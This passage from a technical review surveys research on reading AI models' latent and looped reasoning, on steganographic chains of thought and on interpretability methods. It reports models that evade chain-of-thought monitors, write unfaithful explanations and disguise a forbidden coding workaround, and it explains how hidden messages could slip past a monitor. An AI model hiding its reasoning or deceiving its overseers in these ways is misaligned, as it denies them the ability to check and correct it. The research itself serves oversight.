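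On arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues counted how often a decoded token matched an intermediate result in the written solution. The filler model had more matches than CODI, although it answered only 26 per cent of the problems correctly, against CODI's 42 per cent. In every model, the match between a vector's position and the position of the step it should contain declined quickly over successive steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's comparison against random solutions could not have shown that a model without feedback stores the same numbers, because it only rules out chance matches.

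This result weakens a claim about how latent reasoning works more than it weakens the case for an inventory. An inspector who wants to know if a model has computed 8,100 can use the number whether it came through feedback or from a parallel calculation in the lower layers. The inspector needs to know whether the number affects what the model does.

### Removing, swapping and editing the vectors

Aswal and colleagues tested this first by removing the latent steps altogether. The table gives accuracy with the steps and then without them.

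| Version of GPT-2 Small | Logic puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Filler tokens, no feedback | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed-up stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

The results in the first two rows agree with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's. In the last row, removing the latent steps improved the model's arithmetic, so latent steps can influence answers by making them less accurate.

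A model may also use the vectors when they are present and manage without them when they are not. To check for this, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one question, then on another with a different answer, and copied activations from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the original output, using the KL divergence from the first run's predictions:

recovery = 1 − (divergence after copying / divergence before copying).

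If copying lowers the divergence from 2.0 to 0.5, the recovery is 0.75. On the logic puzzles, copying the activations at the latent steps recovered nothing. On arithmetic, copying the activations at all the latent steps together recovered more than copying those for the entire question in both Coconut models and CODI.

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions in each latent vector to which the model's loss is most sensitive. Multiplying the vector's component along those directions changed answers on the logic puzzles more than multiplying its component along random directions, but only when the factor was large. They conclude that latent vectors vary in how much influence they have, and that it is wrong to sort them into used and unused.

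Tests on larger models had found that latent tokens had little influence on answers. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason with five latent Coconut tokens and, for comparison, in words. They then swapped the reasoning between questions from a general knowledge test. Swapping written steps changed 53 to 75 per cent of the answers, and accuracy fell sharply. Swapping latent tokens changed only 8 to 23 per cent, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points.

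In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues edited the reasoning so that a classifier would no longer recognise the request as harmful. Editing the written steps of Llama 3 8B had the intended effect on the output in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for editing the latent tokens. They conclude that the latent tokens are placeholders and that the models rely on shortcuts, such as a bias towards certain answer options.

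The training data may explain part of this. The models were trained on PrOntoQA, one of the two datasets on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent tokens almost entirely unnecessary. A model that could solve its training problems without latent tokens is unlikely to rely on them in a knowledge test. The results are good evidence about those models, but they don't show that larger models in general ignore latent reasoning.

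Chang and colleagues, who studied models with up to 8 billion parameters, are more positive. They found that a simple linear map could turn the latent vectors into close approximations of the model's internal states during written reasoning, and they call the vectors faithful encodings of the steps. Yet removing every latent vector changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Replacing the latent sequence with one from another question changed 2.5 per cent, while replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95 per cent. Small edits to the vectors, designed to make the correct answer more likely, changed up to 24 per cent. These edits show that the vectors can affect the answer, but not how much they normally do.

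### What repeats at each loop

In looped models, much of what an inspector would see repeats. Blayney and colleagues studied four models, including Huginn, Ouro with 1.4 billion parameters, and a version of Llama converted to run in loops. They compared the residual stream at each layer with its state after 128 loops. In three of the four, the state at each layer quickly stopped changing from one loop to the next, but Ouro never settled. Different layers settled on different states, so those three models repeated the same cycle of vectors.

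The original input makes this stability possible. Ignoring the nonlinear part, Blayney and colleagues write one loop as

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be,

where e is the original input. If A simply halves its input and Be is 1, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. For the converted Llama, the figure that corresponds to one half is 0.48. Without the original input, A leaves the state unchanged, and nothing in the linear part pulls the state towards a fixed value. This analysis doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the residual stream.

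As the states settle, the attention patterns settle too, and each layer takes on a constant role. In ordinary models, early, middle and late layers tend to do different kinds of work, from combining information across the text to refining the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models often go through a similar sequence in every loop. In the converted Llama, the layers before and after the loop handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Blayney and colleagues knew of no ordinary model whose attention matched Huginn's.

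A feature inventory for such models might not need a separate dictionary for every loop. Once the states have settled, layer 3 holds almost the same vector in loop 20 as in loop 21, so one list covers both. The later loops then add very little computation, so counting virtual layers can overstate how much hidden reasoning a model does. The early loops would need closer study because their states are still changing. Ouro's attention patterns were similar over the first eight loops but changed later, so a list made for early loops might not fit late ones.

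### One step per loop

A loop that settles on a fixed state seems badly suited to a long series of different steps. An earlier attempt to decode Huginn found only limited evidence that each pass through the loop performs a separate step. But intermediate steps are hard to look for in ordinary text, because nobody knows what they should be.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Inside the Loop* by using an artificial task. The input lists, in random order, the links between 16 numbered nodes arranged in a cycle. The model has to follow a certain number of links from a given node and name the node it reaches. From 3, for instance, four links might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. The researchers trained small models from scratch on the final answers and never used the intermediate nodes as targets.

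They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read each node from the residual stream. In a model that runs four layers eight times, the nodes became readable one after another over the loops. In an ordinary 32-layer model that had also learned the task, no node after the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30.

To test whether the looped model uses these nodes, Sesodia and colleagues took its state partway through one question and inserted it into a run with the same cycle but a different starting point. When they did this after the second loop, two of three trained models always finished the first question's route and gave its answer. The third did so after the sixth loop. This is stronger causal evidence than most work on Coconut provides, though inserting a state from a different cycle seldom had the expected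 effect.

The same layer holds different nodes in different loops, such as 11 in one loop and 6 in a later one. Older nodes remain readable for about two more loops, so a list of features would show several nodes active together without marking which is current. The loop number doesn't show which node is current either, because models with enough loops usually followed about one link per loop, but a model with only four loops followed several in each.

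The probes recovered the nodes in most of the trained models, while the logit lens tracked every step in only one model for each number of loops. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the earlier study of Huginn may have missed some structure because it used lenses but not probes. But training a probe requires examples with known intermediate steps, which someone looking for an unknown plan doesn't have.

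### Models that never learned from written solutions

The most encouraging results come from Coconut and CODI models, which learned to reason by training on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this training may be why the steps are readable, and that their methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

Some evidence suggests that training affects whether a model searches in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work in which models trained from scratch to reason latently searched in parallel on ProsQA, while models converted from ordinary language models did not. The models trained from scratch had only two layers. In a parallel search, a vector may be an average of many possible positions, and someone who reads only the top token would miss most of them.

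Sesodia and colleagues found that step-by-step structure can appear in looped models without written solutions, but their task has exactly one correct node at each step. They also trained the models on every route length from 1 to 15, which may have encouraged a separate state for each link. Neither condition holds for general pretraining, and they don't claim that the same structure would appear there. Their largest model had about 26 million parameters.

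Developers could instead make readability part of the training. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, describe a method called LOTUS that places a block of latent tokens after the question and runs the model over all of them several times. The training loss is

loss = answer loss + λ × step loss.

The step loss is low when the model's output matrix turns each latent vector into the corresponding token of a written solution. The number λ sets the weight of this loss.

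According to Fan and colleagues, earlier latent methods fall behind written reasoning above about 1 billion parameters, and the gap grows with model size. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the latent method LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on school arithmetic. It cut reasoning time by a factor of 2.5, and by a factor of 6.9 with longer solutions in ordinary language. If these results hold for larger models, developers will have more reason to adopt latent reasoning.

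The vectors also remained readable. Decoding them recovered most of the expected tokens, along with some valid alternatives that were not in the training solutions. But the model answers using the full vectors, not the decoded tokens. Training ensures that each vector contains the written step, but the vector can also contain information that doesn't appear in the decoded tokens.

### Deployed frontier models

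It is not publicly known whether any deployed frontier model used latent reasoning by October 2026. The clearest evidence is Pachocki's statement, mentioned earlier, that OpenAI's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Feeding back even six vectors would make the longest path that doesn't pass through text about seven times as long. If Pachocki was counting the depth between written tokens, his statement rules out Coconut-style reasoning in these models but allows a modest loop, such as running every layer twice.

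Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 4.6 has a limited capacity for opaque reasoning. That claim would be hard to defend if the model reasoned at length in vectors, but it does not cover later Claude models. Little is public about other developers' closed models, so whether they reason this way remains an open question.

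## Steganographic chain of thought: written steps that carry a second meaning

A written chain of thought helps an inspector only if the model uses the words with the same meaning a reader would give them. A model could in principle write reasoning that reads as ordinary English but encodes other information for its later forward passes to use. Researchers call this steganographic reasoning.

### The prisoners' problem

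Steganography means hiding a message inside another message that looks innocent. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) gave the standard statement of the problem, which Simmons first posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange and will punish them if he finds a code. Encryption would not help, because scrambled text would show the warden that they have a secret. They need letters that look innocent to him but still carry information to the other prisoner.

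In a chain of thought, the same model plays both prisoners, because one forward pass writes the words and later passes read them. The warden is the person or program monitoring the text. The reasoning is steganographic if it looks ordinary to the monitor but carries further content that later passes use and the monitor cannot recover. In the payments example, this would happen if a routine remark about a recipient also signaled to later passes that the running total was close to 10,000.

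### Measuring what an outsider misses

Classical methods detect steganography by comparing a message with a sample of messages known to have no hidden meaning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody has such a sample for model reasoning, because collecting one would require already knowing which texts have no hidden meaning. They instead propose measuring what different readers can do with the text.

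Choose a question and a way of scoring answers to it, such as accuracy. For each kind of reader, let

gain = best score with the text − best score without it.

The steganographic gap is then

gap = gain of the model − gain of the outsider,

where the outsider is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Suppose that both score 40 per cent without the text. With it, the model scores 90 per cent and the outsider 50. The gains are 50 and 10 points, so the gap is 40 points. Dividing by the model's gain gives 0.8, which means that the outsider misses four fifths of the benefit.

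Anwar and colleagues count a text as steganographic if the gap is positive. The result depends on the choice of outsider, since a more capable one may work out the code. It also depends on the question, because a text can state the answer to a sum plainly while hiding other information. The gap reflects only effects that appear during the test, so a test that ends today will show no gap if a hidden remark changes only what the model does next month.

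In one experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications whose tone reflected the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the summary. Any competent reader can detect tone, so this was not a secret channel. With the summaries, an outsider predicted the decisions as accurately as the model did (88 per cent). The outsider gained about twice as much from the summaries as the model did because it started from a lower score, so the gap (the model's gain minus the outsider's) was negative.

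### Three things that are easily mistaken for it

An unfaithful explanation gives reasons other than those that produced the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of health questions, called Patient Opinion, in which experimenters made a change that shifted the model's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. To distinguish this from steganography, one can test whether the text helps the model or an outsider infer the change. If it helps neither, the gap between their gains is zero and the real cause is missing from the text.

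Omissions like this are common. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. But a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. Exame also describes later work in which, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed under other measures.

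Illegible shorthand is a different problem. On a physics question, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote "20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)" instead of prose. A capable outsider who knows the physics can follow this line, so the gap for such a reader should be small. If even capable outsiders could not follow a model's shorthand, the gap would be positive, and the formal definition would count the shorthand as steganographic. Simmons's definition would not, because the warden can see that there is something he cannot read. The difference matters in practice because a monitor can flag text for being unreadable, but that check would miss a code hidden in text that reads normally. Anwar and colleagues note that strange wording may be a harmless by-product of training, so it does not prove that a model is using a code.

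*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is roughly whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Shorthand scores low on legibility, and an explanation that skips steps scores low on coverage. A steganographic text could score high on both if its visible reasoning were sound and the hidden content served another purpose.

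Finally, the words in filler text don't matter. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question in its chain of thought, the model described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. One could test whether it used these words by replacing the description with another unrelated passage of the same length. If the answers stay the same, the model was not using the words.

The filler-token experiments showed that some models gain accuracy from a row of dots and others hardly do. If the outsider is one that hardly gains, the formal definition will give a positive gap even though the dots carry no message. Measuring each reader's gain against unrelated text of the same length, instead of against no text, would correct for this.

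| | Reads like ordinary reasoning | Later passes use the words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Unfaithful explanation | Yes | Sometimes | Zero for the omitted cause |
| Illegible shorthand | No | Yes | Depends on the outsider |
| Filler text | No | No | Zero, if compared with other filler |

The definition doesn't require intent. In Macar and colleagues' hint experiment, a model kept drifting towards the hinted answer after the hint was removed, because of the sentences it had already written. If a different model continuing from those sentences drifted just as much, the influence would be public, like the tone of the loan summaries. If only the original model drifted, the gap would be positive even though nobody had planned it.

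### Where the hidden content enters and leaves the text

Steganography seems to defeat the plan of reading the text and the feature inventory together. But the hidden content has to enter the text and later leave it, and both events take place inside single forward passes. This gives the inventory a chance:

1. The pass that writes the remark must represent the hidden content, or the content could not affect the choice of words.
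2. A pass that reads the remark must recover the content, or it could not affect what the model does next.
3. Each of these representations lies within one pass, so a complete per-layer inventory has an entry for it.
4. The convention that links the remark to the content is not part of either pass's state, so no per-pass list has an entry for it.

In the payments example, an entry for "total close to 10,000" would be active when the model writes its routine remark and again, hundreds of tokens later, when it postpones a payment. An inspector might notice that the first activation does not match the visible text. This mismatch alone is weak evidence, because models represent many things they don't write down.

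Finding the same entry at both ends doesn't prove that the remark carried a message between them either. The later pass could have added up the payments again or read the total from the stored keys and values. To rule this out, the inspector would have to change the remark and see whether the later entry disappears.

The fourth premise is true of lists of features but not of circuits. The convention is stored in the model's weights, and an attribution graph of the writing pass could show that the "close to 10,000" feature makes the remark more likely. A graph of the reading pass could trace the same feature back to the remark. Together, the two graphs would reveal the convention, at least on that prompt, to an inspector who knew which two passes to examine.

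The second premise fails if the content is spread thinly over many tokens. For example, the hint in Macar and colleagues' experiment made the model write "Wait" less often. Suppose a model normally writes the word 10 times in a trace, and 7 times after a hint. A difference of three can easily arise by chance, so one trace is weak evidence of a hint. Over 100 traces, the difference would be obvious. The hint can influence the answer without any single pass computing that there was a hint.

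A hidden step in a calculation must be more precise than a concealed bias. If later passes have to add 2,700 to a total of 8,100, some pass must recover exactly 8,100, even if the text carried it in many small pieces. The argument from the two ends is therefore much stronger for concealed calculations and detailed plans than for a concealed bias.

The first and third premises also have weak points. A learned habit may affect word choice without any feature representing its purpose, as Smith's argument about tacit computation suggests. A dictionary trained on ordinary text may have no latent for a meaning the model seldom uses, which would leave both ends in the reconstruction error.

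### How readable reasoning text is at present

Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if readers can learn from it what they need to know about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect monitorability in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with contributors from most leading AI developers. On hard tasks the model needs the text as working memory, and on easier ones it often writes out its reasoning anyway. They think people can normally understand this text because models learn from human language first. They concede that a model could use tokens with meanings completely different from their usual ones, and that the text could omit incriminating reasoning even on a hard task.

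They also warn that monitorability is fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning legible, and rewarding the reasoning for looking good may make it less honest. The paper asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that, under the European Union's code of practice, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

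In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Its post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, is about controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. A model that cannot do this on request is less likely to be able to disguise its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3 per cent of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had reduced models' controllability by a factor of more than ten.

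GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reversed the pattern. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed these instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Its controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not found the cause, though it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training.

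A second model that saw only the chain of thought was also less accurate at judging what Astra had done than what GPT-5.6 Sol had done, at most lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, or almost none. In several tests the difference largely disappeared when the two models' texts were equally long, but it persisted in Patient Opinion and one other test. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal code organisation. These are mostly cases of missing text and unfaithful explanation.

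OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports a decrease in monitorability but no evidence of steganographic reasoning. The system card makes the stronger claim that the model does not seem able to hide reasoning that a task requires. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests could miss a convention for encoding reasoning that formed during training if the model did not connect it with the instruction. Controlled experiments have shown that models can learn encoded reasoning, though Anwar and colleagues describe current models' abilities as nascent.

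Anthropic has also tested for encoded reasoning by paraphrasing a model's reasoning, training the original base model on either the paraphrases or the originals, and comparing the results. A difference suggests that the exact wording carried information the paraphrases lost. Anwar and colleagues object that the results may differ because the paraphrases dropped legitimate steps, and that they may match only because the base model failed to learn the code.

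OpenAI infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. That limit is becoming less reassuring, because tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cited in the system card, suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations. The hidden content would have to appear there if the argument from the two ends is right.

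Later evidence supports this. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models reason better without text, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase controllability. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect proxies but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

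Readable text can even make a monitor miss more violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19 per cent of violations when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Another possibility is that the written justifications swayed the monitor's verdicts, which would require no hidden meaning.

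## Lists whose entries span layers and steps

A layer-by-layer list of features misses computation spread across layers and tokens partly because each entry is a direction at one layer and one position. Researchers could list other things instead, such as pieces of the model's weights, whole circuits, the contents of an internal channel that many parts of the model share, or patterns over stretches of text.

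### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition writes a model's weights, which are the same for every token and input, as a sum of components chosen so that the model needs only a few at a time. A component may include parts of several weight matrices, so one entry can describe a computation spread across several layers.

The earlier feature split between two layers shows what this could achieve. Suppose that each layer is a single matrix, and that both layers read a (the message comes from a tester) along the direction r and b (it asks for code) along the direction s. Layer 1 writes a + b along d, and layer 2 writes a − b along d. The matrices are

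W₁ = drᵀ + dsᵀ, W₂ = drᵀ − dsᵀ,

where drᵀ measures its input along r and writes the result along d. Grouping the two drᵀ terms gives a component that spans both layers and is in use exactly when a is present. The dictionaries trained on each layer's output had no such entry. Duplicates also become rarer, because the residual stream carries a persistent feature forward without using any weights, unless a later layer amplifies it.

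Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), an early method, estimates each component's influence on the output to decide which components matter. Each component covers the full set of weights, so storing 1,000 of them would take 1,000 times the model's memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) calls APD impractical because it needs too much computation and is sensitive to training settings. The paper's alternative, SPD, needs less computation and recovers the known mechanisms of toy models better. It splits each matrix into simple pieces like drᵀ, called subcomponents, and removes random amounts of them to see which ones the model needs.

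### The objective of VPD

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend SPD to a complete language model with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). For each matrix they write

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave over. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates the importance of each subcomponent at each token position, from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged. If it is 1, the subcomponent has to stay.

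Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

1. the change in the output when random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents are missing;
2. the change when an optimiser chooses those amounts to do as much damage as possible;
3. the total of the importance values;
4. an extra penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens;
5. the size of Δ.

The first two terms require that the model still work when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is removed. For example, if a message contains b but not a, layer 1 writes b and layer 2 cancels it. Removing both subcomponents that read b doesn't change the output, but removing only one does, so VPD has to count both as important. A method that removed all the unimportant subcomponents together could leave both off the list.

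The same requirement rules out a lookup table, which would have a separate component for each training text. Each component would reproduce the model's output on its own text and be the only one marked as important there. The components would fit the training data perfectly without explaining how the model works. But VPD's test would partly switch on many of the other components too, and they would spoil the output.

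The fourth term discourages merging separate circuits into one subcomponent, a problem that Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate with a theoretical toy network. The network packs 64 circuits into layers of width 21, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share neurons, so adding up a group's eight pieces gives a single piece of the same simple form. The third term does not favor keeping the eight pieces separate. The fourth does, because a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens incurs a penalty proportional to n log₂(1 + n). If a group is active on 800 tokens, divided equally among its circuits, n log₂(1 + n) is about 7,700 for one merged subcomponent, compared with a total of about 5,300 for eight separate ones.

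### The largest decompositions by 2026

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP blocks, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the embeddings. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, with an average of 205 at each token position.

The number of subcomponents in use may reflect something about the model, because it stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count) when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

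VPD also splits up attention, which attribution graphs usually treat as fixed. One attention layer used 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, making 720 pairs. One pair accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing that pair's contribution from the attention scores destroyed this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small's blocks into 442,368 components, the largest decomposition of a whole model's blocks. Its method ties each component to a feature in the activations and trains it to reproduce the output of its own matrix. The paper also decomposes single matrices from larger models, including Qwen-3-8B.

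In one comparison, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same component, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The model scored 62 per cent with Cao and colleagues' components for a matrix from Gemma 2 2B and 57 per cent for one from Qwen-3-8B. With VPD's components, it scored 20 and 22 per cent. These results cast doubt on a May 2026 post, read aloud by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), in which VPD's developers call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But Cao and colleagues trained VPD themselves, on one matrix at a time. They also left VPD's removal tests out of their own method because including them had mixed or negative effects, so their method could produce components that fit the data without being parts of the mechanism.

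Entries that span several matrices are still mostly a plan. VPD trains subcomponents within single matrices, and a later clustering step groups those that tend to be important at the same token position. Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the groups, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. They note that the clustering can miss such a head because its query and key parts may never work at the same position. A commenter on the forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that the method would struggle to separate circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

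Parameter decomposition therefore helps most with features that several layers build together. It gives the instructions of a procedure more reliably than a list of activations does, but it does not give the order in which a model uses them over hundreds of tokens.

### The cost of listing circuits

Making each circuit an entry would address missing procedures directly. The difficulty is the number of combinations. The 10,000 subcomponents in the four-layer model form about 50 million pairs, which a computer can check easily. The components of GPT-2 small form 98 billion. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million latents, and these form

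30,000,000 × 29,999,999 / 2 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs.

A program that tested a million pairs of latents a second would need 14 years to test them all. There are about ten million times as many groups of three, and a procedure such as adding up payments and comparing the total with 10,000 involves more than three latents.

Ranking the pairs first avoids having to test every one. Cao and colleagues score a pair of components by multiplying how much the first writes when the second is active by how well the first's write direction matches the second's read direction. They tested this on a task where GPT-2 small reads a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and has to supply the other. The highest-scoring pairs linked components in heads at layers 3 and 5, which respond to repeated names and to text that follows names, to a head at layer 8 that steers the model away from the repeated name.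 Removing one query component and one key component from the layer 8 head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern.

Ranking works for a complete list only if the connections are sparse. Suppose each of the 30 million latents had just 100 outgoing connections that mattered. The result would be a long but manageable list of 3 billion connections, or one in 150,000 of the possible pairs. But there would still be 30 million × 100³, or 3 × 10¹³, chains of four latents. Listing whole procedures would also require the latents to form fairly separate groups. If each latent belonged to at most three circuits, and each circuit had 30 latents, there would be at most 3 million circuits.

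The connections left off the list must also have a negligible combined effect. If 400 latents are active with the value 1, and each has an unlisted connection of 0.01 to the same later latent, they add 4 to its input, which could be enough to activate it. A large model would have to satisfy these conditions on every input. Existing evidence doesn't show that any large model does, and the earlier attempt to train transcoders with sparse connections lost accuracy.

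A theoretical result is more encouraging. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. If this holds for language models, they may perform fewer distinct computations than you would expect from the number of features they store.

A circuit entry would also have to describe how its parts combine. Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs between subcomponents. They note that these graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Their preliminary analysis suggested that subcomponents interact at the neurons in simpler ways than they might have, but they call this result far from definitive.

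### Words the model is disposed to say

If the parts of a model communicated mainly through a shared channel, an inspector could read the channel instead of checking every pair of parts. With 30 million latents and 100,000 possible entries in the channel, there would be 3 × 10¹² possible connections between latents and entries, 150 times fewer than the number of pairs of latents.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports evidence of such a channel in Anthropic's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and that information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared workspace. The paper compares how the brain and the model function and takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

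To find the channel, the researchers looked for representations that make the model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one position would change the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. Averaging these measurements over many positions and 1,000 prompts gave a matrix J for the layer. For a new vector h from that layer, the score of every token in the vocabulary is

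scores = U · norm(Jh),

where norm is the model's usual normalisation and U is its output matrix. They call this the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing.

The averaging matters because almost any representation might lead to a particular word in a single prompt. Averaging leaves only a general tendency to produce the word. This gives each token a direction at each layer, and Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the vectors that can be built by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

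The researchers then changed the contents of the J-space. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider component for an ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the spider direction wasn't just encoding the answer 8.

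In a further test, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they also held the concept's J-space content fixed.

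The lens can show several steps in order. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. The labels also help an inspector recognise duplicates, such as "spider" at two layers, even if its direction has changed. But the list shows only the intermediate results of a procedure, so the inspector still has to infer the procedure.

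### What the channel leaves out

The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the model does a great deal without it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

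Line breaks gave a similar result. The model could continue a text with lines of the right width without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, it used the same information, and the number appeared there. Gurnee and colleagues call processing that doesn't depend on the J-space automatic, and say that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space. A plausible example is a model that has learned to postpone payments habitually.

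Some content may be missing only because the lens is imperfect. The lens covers only single-token concepts, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. In a test of 16 simple functions, such as naming a country's capital, swapping the input gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and number words did especially badly. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't match. An inspector looking for a running total would need to know which explanation is correct. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the experiments described here all used Anthropic's models.

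### Dictionaries over stretches of text

None of these lists has entries for patterns over many tokens. A temporal sparse autoencoder tries to add some by assuming that certain features change slowly. A simple version adds this penalty to the usual training loss for some of its latents:

λ(c(t) − c(t−1))²,

where c(t) is the latent's coefficient at token t and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A latent for "this is a ledger of payments" would have a low penalty because it stays active throughout the ledger. Other latents remain free to change with every word. The method should therefore recover the topic, language or purpose of a passage as one steady entry instead of many brief ones.

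Gurnee and colleagues' measurements suggest where this assumption fits. In the middle layers, the lens's top word tended to stay the same across neighbouring tokens, while in the first and last layers it persisted little more than chance would predict. Even in the middle layers, content could change abruptly. When a list of animals was followed by a list of colours, most of the animals disappeared from the readout after a single colour. A slow latent would blur that change. It could also miss the comparison of the running total with 10,000, which may happen at only one token.

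A dictionary can instead take in vectors from several positions at once, much as a crosscoder takes in several layers. In the earlier example, the model misbehaved when the bits at two positions differed. A dictionary that covers both positions can have one entry for "the first bit without the second" and another for the reverse. But it would learn these entries because they help compress the data, whether or not the model compares the bits.

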